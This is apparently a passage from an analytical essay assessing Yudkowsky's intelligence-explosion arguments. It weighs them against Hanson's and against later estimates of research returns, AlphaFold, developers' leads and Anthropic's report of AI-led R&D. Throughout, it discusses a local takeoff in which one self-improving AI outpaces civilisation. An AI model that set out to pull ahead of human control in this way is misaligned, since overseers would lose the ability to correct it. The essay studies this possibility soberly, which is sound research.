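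The history of innovation makes a huge jump improbable for any given project, but a local takeoff requires only one such jump. It also doesn't require the project to start with a tiny share of the world's resources, as in Hanson's scenario. The leading AI developers of 2026 are large companies with enormous data centres, and one of them could pull ahead.

Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards Hanson's view. He had expected a local takeoff mostly because he expected high returns, and partly because the AI designs of 2013 were so varied and incompatible. Hanson had argued that successful methods would reduce this variety. Chess programs had also improved faster once programmers published their code and shared algorithms. Yudkowsky wrote that these points had shifted him "significantly" towards thinking that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

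### Whether one AI could outpace civilisation

A local takeoff also requires one AI to do more useful research than billions of people. Yudkowsky thought this possible because he expected adding minds to help less than making them larger or faster, and improving their design to help most. He wrote this as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality".

A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Yudkowsky doubted that ten times as many researchers would be a net gain if each had a brain one-fifth as large. He ranked brain quality highest because no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. When he made a similar claim in 2008, Hanson replied that economists already had detailed models of products that improve. Hanson thought the dispute was about how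 easily anyone could improve the parts of a mind and how much the better parts would add, which Yudkowsky's ranking doesn't establish.

Yudkowsky also thought civilisation was a weaker competitor than it looks. Seven billion people, each with 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 100 firings a second, perform around 10²⁶ operations per second. But most people aren't scientists, and most scientists don't work on problems relevant to a self-improving AI. Scientists also sleep, spend years in school learning what others already know, and have to explain their ideas in words. Bureaucracies waste some of their work, and their brains did not evolve for science. Yudkowsky suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much effective computing power as civilisation applies to the relevant problems.

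He doesn't calculate a total, but we can work out how large it would have to be. An AI with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, performs 10²⁰ in all, so the human losses would have to multiply to a million. If one person in a thousand does research, for a quarter of the hours in a week, those losses multiply to 4,000, and the others would have to supply the remaining factor of 250. This is possible, but it assumes that the AI gets as much from each operation as a brain does.

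Yudkowsky's example of people combining badly is a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov and "the World", played over the internet. More than 50,000 people took part. About 5,000 voted on a typical move, and several strong young players coordinated them. The World played far better than its best individual members could have, but Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. Kasparov's brain had about 10¹⁴ synapses, compared with 10¹⁸ for the voters. Yudkowsky later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World's forum during the game, while his opponents could not read his thoughts, and that this weakened the evidence "substantially". Even without that advantage, it would be a single game, and voting is only one way of combining people's work.

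Yudkowsky's broader evidence is that science has not sped up in proportion to the number of scientists. He mostly blames human institutions, which an AI could avoid. But he acknowledges that problems may instead be getting harder, or that discoveries may have to come one after another. In either case, an AI that added more hardware would also get disappointing returns.

The human inefficiencies are better evidence that AIs could overtake people than that one AI could overtake the rest, because rival AIs wouldn't need sleep or twenty years of school either. Yudkowsky considers a related objection, that AIs might have to spend most of their effort earning a living, as people do. He answers that an AI could do simple paid work with little computing power. He then imagines Hanson replying that other AIs would compete for the same work and drive down the pay, and responds that a local takeoff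 would leave one AI well ahead of such competitors. This response defends the consistency of the local takeoff scenario, but it assumes a local takeoff and so gives no reason to expect one.

### Slow experiments and protein folding

Fast thinking helps less where researchers have to wait for equipment. Yudkowsky notes that mathematicians are limited mainly by their own thinking, whereas astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. Because most laboratories close overnight, he infers that in most fields the work is limited more by researchers than by instruments.

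That may be true at human speed, but it would change as thinking got faster. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times faster. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would wait 8,200 subjective years for a seventy-two-hour laboratory order. Yudkowsky accepts that slow equipment could keep growth from becoming prompt supercritical, as delayed neutrons did in Fermi's pile.

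He replies that an AI would look for the routes with the least waiting. An investment that returns 0.1% an hour beats one that returns 100-fold in a year, because hourly reinvestment gives more than 6,000-fold over the year if the opportunities last. The AI could also learn more from data people had already collected. Yudkowsky's usual example was protein structure prediction, working out a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence. If an AI could solve this by thought alone, he suggested, molecular nanotechnology was "liable to follow very soon thereafter".

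In late 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins. In a blind contest, most of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements. Six years later, nobody has built the molecular factories that Yudkowsky described.

Structure prediction was therefore not the last major obstacle to nanotechnology. Engineers also have to design new proteins, predict how they will move and fit together, and test whether they work. Yudkowsky imagined a general intelligence that could predict structures and then plan all the later steps. AlphaFold only predicts structures, so its success doesn't show whether such an AI could build nanotechnology quickly. Structure prediction is also a poor sign of general superintelligence, because a specialised program managed it without redesigning itself.

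AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a better algorithm can get much more out of existing data, but it worked only because people had already done the slow experiments.

### How far apart developers are now

AlphaFold finished far ahead of every other team in the 2020 protein structure prediction contest. That doesn't fit Yudkowsky's picture of a global takeoff, where nobody can solve 90% of structure prediction before someone else can solve 88%. But the lead did not last long. DeepMind described its approach in outline, and by July 2021 researchers at the University of Washington had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy. DeepMind published its own code that month.

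The leading developers of general AI are closer together. Hanson (2022) observed in *Foom Update* that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and called this weak evidence against one system becoming vastly better than the rest. In late 2026 several companies still compete at the front, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so comparisons of public models understate their lead.

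Hanson was largely right that designs would converge. Most leading language models use the same kind of neural network, the transformer. Developers still can't easily move a skill from one trained model into another, which is closer to Yudkowsky's local scenario. But they can read the same research, hire each other's staff and train a model on a rival's answers. Yudkowsky expected AIs to relearn skills from data rather than exchange them directly, and thought this would help leads last. Relearning has turned out to be easy enough for rivals to follow within months.

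A lead of a few months is small only while progress is slow. If rivals need four months to copy the leader, the leader's output is 26% higher than theirs when output doubles every year, and 16 times theirs when it doubles every month. The lead would grow less if AI also helped rivals copy faster.

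## The open problem and later attempts to measure returns

The arguments from chips, hominids and rival projects are informal, and Yudkowsky ends his 2013 report by asking others to formalise them. He proposes three steps. First, a researcher takes one person's position, writes it as growth curves relating cumulative investment to output, and states which curves that person thinks history has ruled out. For example, someone who thinks linear gains in intelligence always take exponentially larger brains would have to explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Second, the researcher puts several positions into one common model to show which assumptions lead to which outcomes. Third, the researcher builds a set of curves broad enough to contain something like the truth, gives more weight to simple and regular ones, updates the weights on the historical record and makes predictions.

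Yudkowsky expected the third step to give a few yes-or-no answers but no precise growth rates. He thought the whole project might take a PhD thesis or a funded team, and he did not carry out even the first step for his own position. His prediction of an explosion rests on an informal judgement that history rules out most regular return curves that wouldn't produce one. Google DeepMind researchers later wrote, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that Yudkowsky "formalizes" the intelligence explosion "through an economics lens". That gives him too much credit, because he named the quantity to measure and described the formal work but left others to do it.

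### The questions he wanted answered

Yudkowsky was most interested in questions that would affect policy. One was how steep the curve of self-improvement is near human-level ability, since a steep curve would leave the world little time to react. Another was whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, because smooth growth would make a slowly improving system less worrying. He also asked whether an AI less capable than people could start an intelligence explosion, though he didn't see how anyone would find out.

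Yudkowsky nevertheless guessed how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. Natural selection produced humans after trying perhaps 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms. Computer scientists are far more intelligent than natural selection, but in about sixty years they had tried far fewer designs. Neither had started an explosion. An AI that fell between the two might do so, because it could use each improvement immediately in its next search. Yudkowsky's median estimate was that this would take much more ability than a program that optimises other programs has, but significantly less than many fast copies of John von Neumann would have.

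Yudkowsky did not expect a model to predict when an intelligence explosion would start. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain and used Moore's law to predict when computers would match it. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, several years earlier than he had predicted, but human-level AI did not follow. Yudkowsky's median date for human-level AI was forty-five years earlier than Carl Shulman's.

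### From recalcitrance to r

Later in 2013, MIRI published Katja Grace's study of algorithmic progress in six fields, including chess, the factoring of large numbers and machine learning. Grace found that gains from better algorithms were typically about 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. She didn't compare these gains with the research effort behind them, so her study doesn't give a value for r.

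In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort put into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). If an AI supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) replied that recalcitrance may rise with intelligence as easy discoveries run out. If optimisation power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, their ratio approaches a constant and intelligence grows only linearly.

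Benthall also argued that prediction, a large part of intelligence, is hard for a system to improve by changing itself. A system cannot improve on a perfectly accurate calculation or calculate faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from outside. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far above human ability they lie. Neither author gives units for recalcitrance, so nobody can use the ratio to make a forecast.

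Economists had a model with quantities that people could try to measure. In the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones published in 1995, technology improves through research, but steady improvement requires ever more research effort. If A is the level of technology and I is research effort, then

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers working at once make progress only 41% faster. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

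A grows at a steady rate when effort grows just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In that case, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by that of effort is then λ/β, which is the returns parameter r. If AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and A is how much research each chip can do, then effort is proportional to A and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above one.

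Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for the US economy and for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming (optimising under constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
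| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Chess has the best data, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of the tests its developers ran. Even with this data, the estimate of r depends heavily on the method. Dividing yearly growth in efficiency (55%) by yearly growth in testing (23%) gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the estimate from a full statistical model.

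Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the rate of progress in each of the other software fields, and they measured effort by counting the people who wrote papers. They took their rate for SAT solvers from a sentence in another paper's abstract, which put software progress at least on par with hardware progress. In the US data, they could not rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity, and the figure in the table is based on the assumption that it had some.

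Estimates for AI also fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists several. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave a range of 1 to 4, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. For language models, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

An r below one for software would not rule out acceleration by other routes. In 2026 Davidson, Houlden, Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek modelled several feedback loops together. In one loop, better AI raises economic output, which pays for more chips and data. Loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration alone can sustain it together, although a loop that includes building chip factories runs slowly.

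### How explosive the growth could be

With a power law like the one above, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this rule is specific to power laws. If A grows at the rate A log A, it eventually overtakes every exponential but stays finite at every date, because log A grows only exponentially. A could grow this way if it is the number of AI researchers and each one contributes in proportion to the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from each other.

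Generation time imposes a stricter limit. If each round of improvement takes a fixed time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so the curve cannot have a vertical asymptote, however high the returns are. To reach infinity in finite time, the rounds would have to keep getting shorter fast enough, as they did in Yudkowsky's 1996 example. Ord considers this very unlikely, since training a model or designing a chip always takes some minimum time. Once the rounds stop getting shorter, growth could become a very fast exponential and then level off near some ceiling.

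These papers do not all use r for the same quantity. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent of A in the equation for A's rate of change. Like λ/β, this exceeds one exactly when λ exceeds β, but the two values otherwise differ. For Stockfish, λ is 0.39 and β is 0.48, so λ/β is 0.82 and Ord's r is 0.92.

Ord also argues that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out an explosion, because whether a curve reaches infinity depends on its entire length. This is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's question than for the mathematical one, because getting from present systems to superintelligence would take a finite number of doublings. A good estimate of r over the next ten doublings would help a lot in predicting how quickly they would happen.

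### Cheaper labour or smarter minds

In most of these models, A measures how efficiently AIs use computing power. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and says that the lack of a model of an actual intelligence explosion remains an important gap. Yudkowsky had made the same complaint about Hanson's model of brain emulations. Ord suggests that the efficiency models may still give a lower bound, since AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

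Tadepalli points out that treating research as one interchangeable quantity has the strange implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power. An explosion requires both to improve, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

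Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. He infers from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed one in 49% of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to span the published evidence.

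This is a better model of research labour, but capability still means the share of human tasks that an AI can do. An AI with better research judgement than any person would count only as a more efficient worker. The model therefore leaves out the possibility that Yudkowsky ranked highest, a mind whose quality no number of lesser minds could match.

Progress could also be real but narrow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones that raise economic output. AIs might rapidly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, but only slowly at work that is harder to judge. AIs might also speed up only part of the research, causing a burst of growth that ends when the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck.

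### Whether software can improve without more hardware

AI developers find out which ideas work by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company ran a million AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, each would have very little computing power left for experiments. How much this matters depends on how far careful thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, and their results ranged from no substitution to easy substitution. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental computing, so his 49% would be too high if experiments are the bottleneck.

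Yudkowsky would expect an AI to look for ways to do research with less computing power, perhaps by testing ideas on small models, but this works only if the results carry over to large ones. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the largest scales. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that helped equally at every scale contributed a factor of only about 2.6, and the rest came from changes whose benefit grew with computing power.

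The estimate of r depends heavily on the measure used. Research staff at leading AI companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so if the scale-independent gains were all of software progress, r would be about 0.1. Another estimate in Tadepalli's paper, based on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test, is about 1.4. Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, more than all his other inputs combined.

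These findings weaken Yudkowsky's view that software matters more than hardware. Better algorithms have produced enormous gains, but if most of those gains appear only on large computers, they are not due to software alone. An AI confined to the data centres of 2026 would still have a great deal of hardware and might find many more algorithms that work well at that scale, though nobody knows how many remain to be found.

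### Bottleneck or breakthrough

Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving mind will either stall or break through assumes that slow, steady growth requires returns within a narrow band. In his discussion of unanswerable questions, he gives a general reason to doubt that returns will fall within that band. If you can't predict a quantity even roughly, it probably won't be within a factor of three of a particular value.

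Suppose growth counts as steady if its doubling time changes by less than a factor of two while cumulative research doubles ten times. Steady growth then requires r to be between 0.9 and 1.1. If Tadepalli's uncertainty about efficiency returns follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r falls in this band is about 18%. Over only three doublings, the band widens to between 0.67 and 1.33, and the chance rises to about 55%. So the band is narrow in the long run, as Yudkowsky said, but growth could easily look steady for a while first.

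In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic made the estimate by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and using its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one.

This rapid rise measures AI's share of the work, not the returns on that work. The share can jump when models become good enough to use, even if ideas are getting harder to find. Suppose Claude did its 26% at no cost and the staff moved to the other 74%. If research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, it would go only 1.35 times as fast. In Tadepalli's model, plentiful work can partly replace scarce work, and his central figures give a maximum speedup of about 2.2 times.

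Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the returns. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9% more productive per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, but they also think the returns have been rising.

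On these numbers, the strength of the feedback loop is a little under 0.6, and it would need to reach one to sustain itself. Like a reactor with k below one, the loop would only multiply the growth that comes from extra people and chips, by a bit more than two. This result depends heavily on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The same paper lists a newer estimate of tenfold for all software progress. With that figure and no change in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the loop would already sustain itself. Research effort has probably grown faster too, which would push the threshold back up.

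None of this tests Yudkowsky's prediction directly, because he was describing an AI that mostly improves itself, and Anthropic's staff still supervise the work and keep adding chips. He later argued that progress could be startlingly fast even without self-improvement. In a 2017 post on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, he noted that Go programs had gone from posing no real challenge to professionals to playing far better than them in about two years, because people had improved and simplified the design. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.
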